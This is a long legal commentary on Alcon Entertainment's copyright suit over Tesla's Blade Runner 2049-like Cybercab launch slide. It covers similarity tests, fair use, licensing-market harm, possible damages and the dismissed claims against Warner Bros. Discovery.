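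Alcon also objected that almost any description becomes generic if a defendant cuts enough out of it. The objection is fair, because a ruined city is an idea, but a particular skyline, drawn and lit in a particular way, is expression. But Alcon's fuller description of the setting doesn't help much. It adds that a blade runner in a duster is about to explore the city, which counts K a second time and adds no detail about the buildings.

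### The lesson of *Rentmeester v. Nike*

The closest precedent is probably *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018). In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop in a pose borrowed from ballet. Nike paid him $150 for temporary use of the picture in a slide presentation, and later hired another photographer to shoot Nike's own version. Rentmeester sued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case.

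The court accepted that Rentmeester had plausibly alleged copying, gave his photograph broad protection, and acknowledged "undeniable similarities at the conceptual level". But Jordan's limbs were positioned differently in the two pictures, and his body and the hoop were in different places in the frame. The backgrounds also differed, and only one picture showed the sun. Rentmeester owned his selection and arrangement of such details, but could not own the general idea of Jordan leaping in that pose.

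The decision helps Tesla, because a company can evidently ask for a picture, study it, commission something similar and still not infringe. But the decision was not unanimous. Judge John Owens thought it was too early to reject the claim over Nike's photograph as a matter of law.

Tesla seems to overstate its case when it argues that Image A and the slide differ even more than the two Jordan pictures did. Nike replaced Rentmeester's grassy hill with the Chicago skyline, whereas Tesla's slide kept the ruins and the orange haze. Jordan is also a real person whom no photographer could own, while K and his costume are invented.

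Alcon argued in 2025 that *Rentmeester* didn't apply. In its view, the slide only has to look like a scene from the Las Vegas sequence, not match any one still. Alcon is right that the copyrighted work is the whole film, so Tesla can't win just by pointing out differences from Image A. But a picture can look as though it belongs in a film without copying anything the film's copyright protects.

### The pictures compared

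Tesla gave the most detailed visual comparison in its March 2025 motion. Naturally, its lawyers emphasised the differences.

| Feature | Image A | The slide |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Small, and apparently farther from the camera than the car | The largest thing in the picture, close in height to the buildings |
| Coat | Knee-length | Ankle-length |
| Pose | Back directly to the viewer, apparently walking towards the city | Turned slightly away, looking down at the city |
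| Light | Orange | Orange and misty |
| Ruins | Two crumbling bridges, a round bunker and a futuristic skyline | A different skyline, with no bridges or bunker |
| Vehicle | K's flying car | None |
| Framing | Man and city at about the same level | Man on the right, apparently higher than the city |

**Figure and pose.** Alcon says that the man in the slide, who has close-cropped hair and is seen from behind in near-silhouette, is K. Tesla calls him nondescript. Tesla's argument is strong on this point, because artists have painted lone figures from behind for centuries. In Caspar David Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog*, from about 1818, a man in a dark coat stands on a rock and looks down over a misty landscape. The man in the slide also stands on rocky ground above the view, so in this respect the slide is arguably closer to Friedrich's painting than to Image A.

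The difference in coat length is a poor argument for Tesla, since few viewers would notice it in 11 seconds. Its better argument is that long coats are stock costume. In *Rice v. Fox* (2003), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a masked magician partly because he wore standard magician's clothes. The coat can still help Alcon as part of a larger combination of elements.

**Light** is Alcon's best element because both pictures have the same unusual colour. Tesla says orange light follows naturally from a pessimistic view of a ruined city, but a ruined city can be shown in any colour. Tesla also cites *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), in which the creator of some colour-coded characters sued over *Inside Out*. The Ninth Circuit held that using a colour to represent an emotion is an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. That rules out any claim to orange as a sign of danger, but not a claim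 to the film's combination of orange haze with the shapes of K and the buildings.

Still, Alcon can't claim copyright in an orange sky. When wildfire smoke turned San Francisco orange in September 2020, many people compared the city to *Blade Runner 2049*. The slide might easily remind a juror of the film too, but that wouldn't show that the slide copied protected expression.

Alcon's claim that the slide's setting has no meaningful differences from the film's is hard to accept. The slide lacks the bridges and bunker, as well as the sculptures that appear in several other stills Alcon submitted. Tesla compared the slide with twelve of these stills and found that some showed no man and no skyline. The slide and the film therefore share an orange ruined city, but the slide lacks most of the details that make that city the film's Las Vegas.

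**Vehicle.** Leaving out K's car doesn't excuse Tesla, because copying only part of a picture is still copying. But the car is one of the few elements of Image A that nobody could call stock, so its absence leaves Alcon with less to claim. Alcon can't easily substitute the Cybercab that Musk rode in earlier, because its current complaint covers only the slide and the 11 seconds of recording that show it.

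Tesla also has a strong argument on framing. The slide changes the man's size, height and position, which are the sort of details that decided *Rentmeester*. The words "Not This" matter much less, because adding a caption to an infringing copy would not help Tesla.

Theme and mood add little to Alcon's comparison. Alcon relies on changes between orange and other light, but as Tesla pointed out, the lighting in a still picture can't change. Alcon also undermined its argument by saying in its First Amended Complaint that none of its themes or moods were "themselves protectable by any intellectual property law".

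### Protection for K himself

Copyright can protect a character apart from the story in which it appears. The usual test in the Ninth Circuit comes from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), in which the publisher of Batman sued a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile. The court held that the car was itself a protected character. To qualify, a character must:

- have physical as well as conceptual qualities;
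- be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, with consistent traits;
- be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression.

K has physical and conceptual qualities, but the second requirement is difficult for Alcon. Alcon acknowledged in March 2025 that *Towle* generally requires a character to appear in more than one of the plaintiff's works, and it had not alleged that K did. The orange light is also a problem, because it surrounds K only in the Las Vegas sequence. If a court removes the light from his description, the slide shows only a man with short hair and a long coat.

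Alcon alternatively relies on the "story being told" test, which may suit K better because the film follows him closely. But Alcon concedes that K's role in the story is arguably not physically present in the slide. Even if copyright protects K as a character, Alcon must still show that Tesla copied enough of him.

Alcon also cited *MGM v. American Honda* (1995), in which a judge ordered Honda to stop running a commercial that imitated James Bond. The case shows that a car maker can infringe a film's copyright without using its footage. But the man in Tesla's slide is only standing, whereas Honda's hero had a dry wit, a glamorous companion and a grotesque villain to escape.

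The 2026 ruling in *Ryder v. Cameron*, the suit over the *Avatar* sequels, suggests that Alcon will face a demanding standard. Loeb & Loeb reports that the court required a "very high degree of similarity" between characters and dismissed the claim. But K is only one element of Alcon's case, and Alcon says that even a lightly sketched character can count towards infringement when a defendant has also taken other elements.

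### The combination

Copyright can protect a combination of unprotected elements if the elements are numerous enough and their arrangement original enough. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule strictly in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a case about glass sculptures of jellyfish. Satava could not stop a rival from putting brightly coloured jellyfish inside clear glass, because that combination was too commonplace.

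Alcon had reduced its list from fourteen elements to twelve by the Third Amended Complaint. Tesla says even twelve is inflated, because ten of them describe only the man and the setting, one is a theme that a still picture can't show, and one is the genre. This is a good criticism, since splitting "a man in a long coat seen from behind" into several elements doesn't make it more original.

Alcon cites *Three Boys Music v. Bolton* to support relying on a list of only five elements. Tesla replies that the elements in that case formed a unique compilation, so "It is not merely a numbers game." In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit similarly said that a plaintiff must explain what is original about the arrangement and can't rely on "random similarities scattered throughout the works".

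That warning doesn't fit Alcon's case perfectly, because the slide's similarities all appear in one picture. This also distinguishes the case from *Ryder*, where the court complained that the plaintiff had "cherry-picked" broad similarities from roughly nine hours of film. Alcon's best argument on similarity is probably that a solitary, crop-haired man in a long coat, almost in silhouette against a ruined city in orange haze, is a specific visual arrangement.

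Alcon still has to overcome the differences in framing. The slide doesn't match a description of the arrangement precise enough to include K's position in Image A, but a description without those details comes close to claiming the idea of a lonely man in front of an orange ruin, which copyright doesn't protect.

### Why 11 seconds is not the answer

Tesla's *de minimis* defence, that any copying was too trivial to matter, probably adds little to this part of the case. In *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021), a company had left a photograph of the Indianapolis skyline on its server, where people could find it only through a particular web address or a certain kind of image search. The Ninth Circuit held that the defence depended on how much of the photograph the company had copied, even if it had barely used the copy. So the slide's 11 seconds on screen don't make any copying trivial.

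Tesla would do better to argue that the slide contains too little of the film's protected expression. But Tesla doesn't need that argument if the pictures share only stock material, because it already wins under the extrinsic test. And if the slide took the protected composition of what Alcon calls the film's most recognisable still, a court is unlikely to consider the copying trivial.

### What Musk's words add

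Musk's mention of "Blade Runner" is relevant to whether anyone copied the film because it suggests that he associated the slide with the film. In March 2025, Tesla denied that the remark was an admission and called it a fan's enthusiasm. Tesla contrasted Musk with the plaintiff in *Wozniak v. Warner Bros.* (2024), who had conceded that he wrote a Batman story.

The remark matters much less to the extrinsic test, which compares the works and does not consider the defendant's intent. If Musk had shown a photograph of an empty desert and said he loved *Blade Runner*, nobody would think he had infringed the film. Staying silent would not have protected him if he had shown an actual frame of it.

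Alcon disagrees, arguing that Musk and Tesla engaged in "virtual identical copying" because Musk effectively presented the slide as an illustration of the film. It relies on *Wozniak* and on *Axanar*, the *Star Trek* case. Tesla has the better reading of both, because the judges still compared the works and filtered out unprotected material. In *Axanar*, the defendants had used Klingons, Vulcans and the starship *Enterprise*, and their intent merely supported a conclusion that the comparison already justified.

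Alcon can bring Musk's words back into the comparison only because its complaint covers the 11 seconds of recording in which he speaks, as well as the slide. His words contain no protected dialogue from the film, so a judge should disregard them under the extrinsic test. But jurors applying the intrinsic test might watch the clip with the sound on and hear him say "I love 'Blade Runner.'" Tesla would have good reason to ask Judge Wu to instruct them that a reference to a film is not, by itself, a copy of it.

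## Fair use, the market for film licences and the money at stake

Even if Alcon proves that Tesla and Musk took something copyright protects, they can still win if their use was fair. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors, among any others that seem relevant:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
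- the amount and importance of what the defendant used, compared with the whole work;
- the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value.

Courts weigh these factors together rather than counting how many favour each side. If both of Alcon's theories survive, Judge Wu will need to apply the factors twice, because showing a slide to the public and uploading a film to an image generator are different uses.

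### Why the defence has to wait for evidence

Tesla and Musk wanted Judge Wu to decide fair use from the complaint. In its January 2026 reply, Tesla argued that he already had both works in front of him, and quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that fair use "primarily involves legal work". In that case, Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code for its Android phone software.

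Judge Wu answered with another passage from the same page of the Supreme Court's opinion. There the Court said that fair use may depend on questions of fact, such as how much the defendant copied and whether the copying harmed the market. A jury may have to settle those facts before a judge can decide whether the use was fair.

In his February 2026 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Judge Wu accepted that a court can decide fair use on the pleadings when the outcome is clear. He didn't think it was clear here, because the purpose of the use, the amount used and the effect on the market needed evidence or were at least uncertain. He expected a full assessment "no earlier than at summary judgment", and cited *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit called fair use a mixed question of law and fact.

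*McGucken* is an unfavourable precedent for Tesla. In that case, a publisher illustrated an online article with a photographer's pictures of a lake that briefly formed in Death Valley. The trial judge found fair use, but the Ninth Circuit reversed and held that all four factors favoured the photographer.

Tesla cited cases in which judges ruled on fair use early, but they don't help it much. In *City of Inglewood v. Teixeira* (2015), a city sued a resident for using clips of its council meetings in videos that attacked the mayor, which was plainly criticism. In *Leadsinger v. BMG* (2008), the Ninth Circuit approved an early decision on fair use, but it went against the karaoke company claiming fair use.

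Tesla and Musk bear the burden of proving fair use, so any uncertainty about what Tesla uploaded, or how the slide affected Alcon's licensing business, will count against them. Tesla argued that it didn't need to produce evidence on a motion to dismiss. That is correct, but on such a motion the judge must accept the facts alleged in the complaint, including damage to the market.

### Whether "Not This" comments on the film

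The leading case on how the purpose of a use affects fair use is now *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made fifteen more works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

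The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by making it a comment on celebrity. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him, and the foundation had licensed its version for money. The foundation therefore needed another justification for the copying.

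Courts accept commentary on the original work as one justification for copying it, since it is hard to criticise something without showing it. They call this parody, and distinguish it from satire, which borrows a work to comment on something else. Alcon Entertainment cites *Dr. Seuss v. Penguin Books* (1997), about a book that retold the O.J. Simpson murder case in the style of *The Cat in the Hat*. The Ninth Circuit rejected the fair use defence because the book mocked the Simpson case and not Dr. Seuss.

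Alcon says that Musk likewise commented "with" *Blade Runner 2049*, not "on" it. The film presents its future as a horror to avoid, so a caption reading "Not This" expresses the same view. Tesla answers that the film's message is instead that a dismal future is "inevitable when humans work too closely with robots". That is an odd reading of the complaint Tesla was relying on. The complaint attributes ruin to wrong decisions, which people could presumably avoid.

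Musk's words also favour Alcon on this point. He said he loved *Blade Runner*, and his target was the future that science-fiction films depict, or at most the gloominess of the genre. Tesla quotes Judge Wu's observation in September 2025 that Musk was, "if anything, distancing and/or contrasting" his presentation from the film. But contrasting something with a film doesn't necessarily criticise the film. A cruise line, for example, could contrast its ships with a scene from *Titanic* without commenting on the film.

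Tesla has a stronger argument based on Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans, which the Supreme Court contrasted with his Prince portrait. The Court didn't ask why Warhol had chosen Campbell's over another well-known brand, so Tesla argues that it doesn't have to explain why it chose *Blade Runner* over another bleak film. This is a fair point, but the Court also said that the paintings were partly about the logo itself. Warhol also wasn't using them to launch a product.

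Tesla's argument on similarity, that the slide shows a stock scene anyone may draw, also makes fair use harder to establish. If a stock scene was enough to make Musk's point, he had no need to borrow from *Blade Runner 2049*. Tesla can make both arguments in the alternative, but it will have trouble showing that any borrowing was necessary.

Tesla's most useful precedent may be *Seltzer v. Green Day* (2013). The rock band Green Day had used a street artist's drawing of a screaming face, with a red cross painted over it, in a concert video backdrop. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because the band had treated the drawing as "raw material" for a message about religion. Tesla says the words "Not This" did the same for the slide. The setting is similar, but the drawing had nothing to do with religion, whereas Alcon says the film and the slide share a message. *Seltzer* also came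 ten years before *Warhol*, which made a new meaning less helpful to a defendant.

### The commercial setting

Fair use is harder to establish when a work is used in advertising. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that using a work to advertise a product deserves "less indulgence" than selling a parody for its own sake.

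An advertisement can still be fair use. Paramount promoted a *Naked Gun* comedy by putting the actor Leslie Nielsen's smirking face on a pregnant body, imitating Annie Leibovitz's photograph of Demi Moore. In *Leibovitz v. Paramount* (1998), the Second Circuit held that this was fair use. But that advertisement made fun of the photograph it imitated, which Musk didn't do with *Blade Runner*.

Tesla compares the slide's commercial benefit, which it calls incidental, with Green Day's benefit from the drawing. The comparison is too favourable to Tesla, because Green Day's audience had come to hear songs, while Tesla's had come to see a new car. Alcon also alleges that Tesla held the event to attract investment and advertise its products.

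Alcon also argues that the film and the slide had overlapping purposes because *Blade Runner 2049* itself promotes cars. K's flying car carries a Peugeot badge. *Warhol* makes this argument more plausible, even though few people watch the film to see a Peugeot. In that case, the Supreme Court looked at the particular use in dispute, and magazines were among the customers for photographs like Goldsmith's. If car makers regularly pay to use parts of the film in their promotions, Tesla did something that Alcon normally charges for.

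Alcon's refusal of permission doesn't help it on fair use. 2 Live Crew had also asked for permission, and the song's publisher had refused. The Supreme Court said the refusal didn't weigh against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission.

For the slide, the purpose factor seems to favour Alcon overall. Musk had a message of his own, but he delivered it at a product launch and aimed it at something other than the film.

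### The film, and how much of it the slide used

Copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual work, so the nature of the film slightly favours Alcon, though this factor rarely decides a case. Tesla calls the factor neutral and says Alcon's publication of the film years ago helps Tesla's defence. Alcon's January 2026 brief didn't address the point.

Tesla can argue that it used little, since it showed one picture for 11 seconds. Alcon can answer that a small part of a work may be the most important. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine quoted about 300 words from former President Gerald Ford's unpublished 200,000-word memoir. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't fair use, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book, including Ford's account of why he pardoned Richard Nixon.

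Alcon could make the same argument about its most recognisable still. But the magazine printed Ford's actual words, whereas the slide doesn't reproduce the still. At most, it copies a protected arrangement of the man, the ruins and the light. This factor probably favours Tesla for the slide, unless a court accepts Alcon's view that one picture can copy the story and themes of the whole film.

### The market for car-brand licences

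Alcon says the slide made *Blade Runner 2049* harder to license to car makers. It doesn't say that anyone skipped the film because of the slide.

According to the complaint, car brands regularly pay film and television companies to use parts of their works in promotions, and several bid for an affiliation with *Blade Runner 2049* before and during production. Alcon says its talks over *Blade Runner 2099* at the time of the launch were also about an exclusive affiliation.

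Exclusivity matters because a car maker is partly paying to keep its rivals from being associated with the film. Alcon alleges that non-exclusive licences appeal less to brands and sell for less. A company negotiating over *Blade Runner 2099* might reasonably offer less if the public already associated *Blade Runner* with Tesla.

Under *Campbell*, courts also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread, so Alcon doesn't have to show that one slide destroyed this market. Alcon gives the example of Tesla using the film as the theme of every product launch. Tesla answers that the slide was "an 11-second reference point, not a theme", and that a ruling in its favour wouldn't permit every future use.

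The second part of Tesla's answer misses the point of the test, which is what car makers would pay for if all of them could freely use imitations of the film in their launches. Some would still want a formal partnership, with access to the actors and the real footage, but an exclusive partnership would surely be worth less.

Alcon hasn't yet had to prove any of this. Tesla (2025) argued that Alcon's own allegations showed it wasn't really in the business of licensing the film to car companies. The bidding Alcon describes also took place while a brand could still get its car into the film, so those bids are a poor guide to the price of using a still from it seven years later.

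The talks over *Blade Runner 2099* are therefore more important evidence. If the car brand withdrew or cut its offer after the launch and gave Tesla's slide as the reason, Alcon would have a strong case on market harm. If the brand signed at the price already under discussion, Tesla could argue that the slide did no damage. Tesla denies the harm, but says it doesn't know whether the talks took place.

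Tesla also argues here that the only loss was the fee for a clip licence (permission to show a piece of an existing film), and that this loss wasn't Alcon's. Warner evidently had some clip licensing rights, since according to IPWatchdog's *Blade Runner 2049 Producer Alleges Musk Created Infringing Image with Generative AI* (2024), it wrongly concluded that they allowed it to approve Tesla's use of the still.

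Tesla's description fits its request, which was for a picture rather than a partnership. But the slide wasn't a film clip, so if the contracts left Alcon the right to license new illustrations, the loss would also be Alcon's.

### Whether counting lost fees is circular

If an unpaid licence fee always counted as market harm, the market factor would always favour the owner, because every defendant in a fair use case could have paid the owner and didn't. The argument would also be circular, since the owner is entitled to a fee only if the use wasn't fair.

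Courts have two main ways of avoiding this. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), about an oil company that photocopied scientific articles for its researchers, the Second Circuit counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". An owner therefore can't create a market just by naming a price after somebody has copied its work. Alcon's alleged market would qualify if car brands do buy such licences.

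The other approach is to ignore fees for transformative uses, meaning those that add a different purpose or character. Tesla relies on *Tresóna v. Burbank High School* (2020), in which a licensing company sued over songs performed by a school show choir. The Ninth Circuit held that the company couldn't claim market harm from losing the fee for a transformative use.

Tesla can rely on *Tresóna* only if it first shows that its own use was transformative. If Musk's message about the future was enough to do that, Alcon's lost licence fee would not count as market harm. The fee would count if he merely used the film to promote a car and Alcon can show that a market for such licences exists. The facts also make the comparison harder for Tesla, because the choir director in *Tresóna* taught at a public school, while Tesla was presenting a product to investors and customers.

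### Fair use and the alleged upload

The analysis changes if someone at Tesla put the film or a still into an image generator. The audience wouldn't have seen that copy, so "Not This" couldn't justify it directly. Tesla would have to argue that it made the copy as a step towards a legitimate slide.

Whether fair use would excuse copying the still to make the slide probably depends on the slide itself. If the slide infringes, a court is unlikely to excuse the copy. If the slide takes only ideas, Tesla can compare itself to Accolade, but Accolade had to copy Sega's code to get what it needed, while a Tesla designer could have looked at the still and typed a description.

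Alcon argues that uploading a work to an AI isn't fair use when the user didn't properly obtain the copy or wanted the AI to make an infringing version of the work. It cites *Bartz*, but that case involved a very different kind of copying.

The amount copied would matter much more here than it does for the slide. Alcon alleges that Tesla may have copied all of *Blade Runner 2049*. Tesla denies this, and adds that copying an entire work can be fair. Its examples, *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), involved search engines that reproduced whole photographs as small previews. Those previews had to include the whole photograph to show people what it looked like, but making one slide doesn't require a whole film. Uploading a single still would be considerably easier to defend.

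Alcon says this factor would look better for Tesla if Tesla could prove that it didn't upload even Image A. That is true, but if Tesla uploaded nothing else either, it wouldn't need a fair use defence for uploading.

Tesla's position on market harm is stronger for the upload than for the slide, because a private file on a server wouldn't have made *Blade Runner* look like a Tesla brand. Alcon instead points to Disney's agreement, announced in December 2025, to license its characters to OpenAI for AI-generated images and video. It says this shows that studios can charge for putting their films into image generators. Tesla replies that the deal involved other companies and reportedly included a $1 billion investment by Disney in OpenAI.

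The deal suggests that a market for this kind of use was developing, and courts consider potential markets as well as existing ones. But Disney made it fourteen months after Tesla's launch, for a service open to the public, so it gives almost no indication of what a company would have paid in October 2024 to upload one still.

### What Alcon could recover

If the fair use defence fails, Alcon can choose, at any time before final judgment, either statutory damages or its actual loss plus the defendants' profits from the infringement. The statutory limits are low compared with what Alcon says the film is worth to advertisers.

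| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Statutory damages, innocent infringement | As little as $200 |
| Statutory damages, ordinary range | $750 to $30,000 |
| Statutory damages, wilful infringement | Up to $150,000 |
| Alcon's minimum price for an 11-second use | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| Alcon's estimate for a brand affiliation | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Alcon's past contracts with car brands | Eight figures, so at least $10 million |

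Artnet News' *'Blade Runner 2049' Producers Sue Elon Musk's Tesla* reports the estimate for a brand affiliation that Alcon gave in its original complaint. The maximum statutory award would be only 30% of the lowest figure in that estimate and 1.5% of the highest.

To get more, Alcon would have to prove its actual loss, most likely by showing what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller for the use. Tesla called the affiliation fee "speculative" in 2025, pointing out that Alcon wasn't sure it would have agreed at any price. That doesn't necessarily prevent an award, because the test is the market value of what the defendant took, but Alcon would need reliable comparisons. In *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), the Ninth Circuit agreed that a $1.3 billion award based on a hypothetical licence was too speculative, because Oracle had no history of granting similar licences.

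The eight-figure contracts are a poor guide to the slide's value. A car maker paying that much presumably expected a long campaign tied to a new film, and perhaps a place in the film. Tesla used one imitation of a still, without permission to call itself a partner. The best evidence of the slide's value may be whatever Tesla was prepared to pay Warner for Image A.

Tesla says the price is irrelevant because Warner couldn't grant the rights and Alcon never would have. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later claim that a clip licence was the only thing anyone lost. If that licence is the right measure of the loss, a jury would need to know its price.

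Alcon may also claim profits, but it would have to connect them to the slide. In *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004), the watchmaker used footage of extreme kayaking in its promotions after its licence ran out. The Ninth Circuit accepted a link between the footage and sales at trade shows where Timex had played it, but rejected a claim to profits from the prestige the footage supposedly gave the brand.

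Tesla has a good answer to any claim of this kind. It said in March 2025 that the Cybercab wasn't for sale, so the slide couldn't have produced Cybercab sales. Alcon had also alleged that Musk expected the event to raise Tesla's share price, but the shares fell by almost 9% the next day. Even if some viewers later bought a Tesla, it would be very hard to show that they did so because of the slide, which showed orange ruins for 11 seconds.

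A realistic award might therefore be closer to a licence fee than to the largest figures in the complaint. Legal costs could exceed the damages. Section 505 of the Copyright Act lets a judge order the losing side, whether plaintiff or defendant, to pay the winner's reasonable attorney's fees.

All of these sums would be small for Tesla. Ten million dollars is about 0.01% of its 2024 revenue of $97.7 billion. An order restricting what Tesla and Musk can show in future might matter more to both sides.

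### An injunction

Winning an infringement claim doesn't automatically entitle Alcon to an injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury and that money isn't an adequate remedy. The judge also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Alcon's price estimates support Tesla's defence that money would be enough, because a company that sells affiliations with its film can presumably put a value on losing one. Alcon would answer that it didn't want an affiliation with Musk at any price, and that the damage to exclusivity is hard to measure.

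Alcon would also need to show a risk of further infringement, since an injunction can't undo the launch. The borrowing it alleges at the Cybertruck launch would suggest a habit, but Tesla denies the allegation. The reposted recordings are a simpler basis for an injunction, because they still show the slide.

A judge could meet that concern by ordering Tesla to remove or blur the 11 seconds in the recordings it controls. This would burden Tesla little and leave the rest of Musk's speech intact. In 2024, Alcon requested a ban on using the film's "protectible elements" in connection with Tesla or Musk, which would be much harder to justify. Tesla would have to guess which images of coats and orange skies the ban covered, and the First Amendment gives a judge another reason to avoid vague orders.

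If Alcon proves the upload, it could also ask the court to order Tesla to destroy any unauthorised copy it still holds. Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows such an order as part of a final judgment. This may be the most useful order available for a claim about a private file, since Tesla could otherwise use the file to make another picture.

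## Warner Bros. Discovery and the claims that fell away

Alcon settled with Warner Bros. Discovery in November 2026, when only one of its four claims against Warner was left. If Alcon wins this suit, the court can order only Tesla and Musk to pay it or comply with an injunction.

| Claim | Against Tesla and Musk | Against Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Continues | Dismissed in September 2025, though Alcon could ask to revive it |
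| Vicarious infringement | Dismissed for good in September 2025 | Dismissed in September 2025, though Alcon could ask to revive it |
| Contributory infringement | Left out of the Third Amended Complaint | Settled in November 2026 |
| False affiliation | Dismissed for good in September 2025 | Dropped by Alcon before the September 2025 ruling |

### Landlord or partner

Warner says it rented Tesla a venue under "a straightforward lease agreement", tried and failed to get permission for the film still, and had nothing to do with what Tesla and Musk showed instead. In its defence, Warner argued that the failed request showed only that the company had tried to "go through the proper channels".

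Alcon thinks Warner was much more involved. In its March 2025 brief against Warner, Alcon said a Warner licensing executive had told its staff on the afternoon of the launch that people at the "highest levels" of the company, outside Burbank, had ordered the Burbank staff to clear the film urgently. According to Alcon, the executive said the order was given because the event mattered to the whole conglomerate. Alcon didn't name the executive. It said this person had been its contact at the studio for many years, had meant no harm, and didn't deserve the social media abuse that people sometimes get when Musk is involved.

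Alcon also pointed to the recording of the event, which shows the Warner water tower and guests taking pictures with the Batmobile. An event map seems to show an area named after *Westworld*, Warner's franchise about robots. Alcon inferred that Tesla had paid for an association with Warner's films as well as for the use of its lot. That may be true, but Warner was free to lend out its own Batmobile, and doing so isn't evidence that it chose Tesla's slide.

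Warner's conduct after Alcon refused matters more, but Alcon had little evidence of it. Alcon alleged that Warner either approved Tesla and Musk's use of the film anyway or failed to stop them when it could have. It also alleged, on information and belief, that Warner's licensing staff saw the slide before the show, and that Warner encouraged Tesla to get around the refusal with an AI-generated copy. In his April 2025 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Judge Wu declined to credit these allegations because Alcon had given no facts that made them plausible.

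### Direct infringement and who chose the picture

Warner relied on the same "volitional conduct" requirement as Musk, arguing that it hadn't caused any infringement. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), a publisher of adult photographs sued a company whose servers held copies that users had posted. The publisher lost because the company's system had only responded automatically to its users' actions.

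The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services*, the case about the photograph of the Indianapolis skyline. It said that a company acts volitionally if it exercises control or selects the material. Wilmott managed the server that held the photograph, so it was more than a platform for other people's uploads.

By March 2025 Alcon had narrowed its direct claim against Warner to the public display of the slide, which it said took place on Warner's screens and over Warner's systems. Alcon conceded that merely owning the equipment didn't make Warner directly liable, but argued that Warner had exercised control or selected material by working to get the film for Tesla.

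Judge Wu disagreed. Warner had tried and failed to clear Image A, which never appeared in the show. He found no factual allegation that Warner had selected anything that did appear. This seems right. The opposite rule would discourage studios from asking permission, since one that asked and was refused would be worse off than one that never asked.

Alcon tried again in its Second Amended Complaint, alleging that Warner had done the equivalent of putting Image A into Tesla's shopping cart and moving Tesla into the checkout line. In his September 2025 ruling, Judge Wu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California called this a creative analogy without supporting facts.

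He also found no factual support for Alcon's allegation that Warner had sent Tesla a high-resolution file of Image A. Five months later, he cited Tesla's alleged possession of such a file as one of the facts that made the upload plausible. The rulings are compatible because Tesla could have got the file from someone else, and because displaying the slide is a different act from copying the still.

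### Vicarious infringement

A person can be liable for vicarious infringement without copying anything, if they profit from another's infringement while failing to use a right to stop it. Alcon therefore had to show that Warner had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it.

Alcon relied on *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), a case about a flea market where vendors routinely sold counterfeit recordings. The operator could expel any vendor for any reason, but let the sales continue even after the sheriff raided the market and seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings. Judge Wu thought Warner's position was very different, because the Cybercab launch was a single event and Alcon had alleged no facts showing that Warner knew about the slide before it was on the screen.

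To make the comparison closer, Alcon described Musk in its next complaint as a "Known High Risk" to ignore intellectual property rights. Judge Wu replied that none of the conduct Alcon listed was connected to Warner and some of it took place after the launch.

He found a better comparison in *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007). The defendants there could stop processing payments for websites that sold infringing pictures, but they couldn't take the pictures down. The Ninth Circuit held that this kind of financial pressure wasn't control over the infringement.

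The comparison with Visa is a little generous to Warner, because Warner may have been physically able to cut the picture off if it owned the screens and the livestreaming systems, as Alcon alleged. But somebody at Warner would have had to notice the problem and act within 11 seconds. Alcon also pointed to a contractual right to suspend or cancel the event after an infringement, but Judge Wu answered that this would not have let Warner stop an infringement that had already happened.

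Alcon said it had asked Warner to police the event against any use of the film, and had understood Warner to agree. Judge Wu pointed out that Alcon's request couldn't give Warner a power over Tesla that it didn't already have.

Alcon had just as much trouble showing a financial interest. The leading case was *Erickson Productions v. Kast* (2019), in which a wealth manager's web developer had used three unlicensed photographs on the manager's site. The photographer argued that the manager benefited because the pictures drew customers, saved him licence fees, and let him launch the site sooner. The Ninth Circuit rejected all three arguments and said that an infringement must draw customers, not merely be an "added benefit".

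Alcon had two theories about how Warner profited:

- **The promise of a film.** Alcon alleged that Tesla agreed to pay for the event partly because it expected to use a Hollywood film at no significant extra cost, when such a use ordinarily costs six to eight figures. Judge Wu answered that Tesla and Warner had made their deal before any infringement took place. If Warner earned money from such a promise, it earned it from the promise.
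- **Avoiding a dispute with Tesla.** Alcon alleged that Warner let the infringement happen because Tesla might otherwise have claimed a breach of contract or demanded a lower price. Judge Wu said this would merge the two requirements, because any failure to use a contractual power of control would automatically count as a financial benefit.

The vicarious claim against Tesla and Musk failed for a similar reason. Alcon argued that the slide had moved the audience "semiotically" towards buying Tesla's cars and shares, but Judge Wu found its allegations that the slide was a draw too conclusory. He complained that, in answering both motions, Alcon had ignored *Erickson*, the only published Ninth Circuit decision the defendants had cited on the point.

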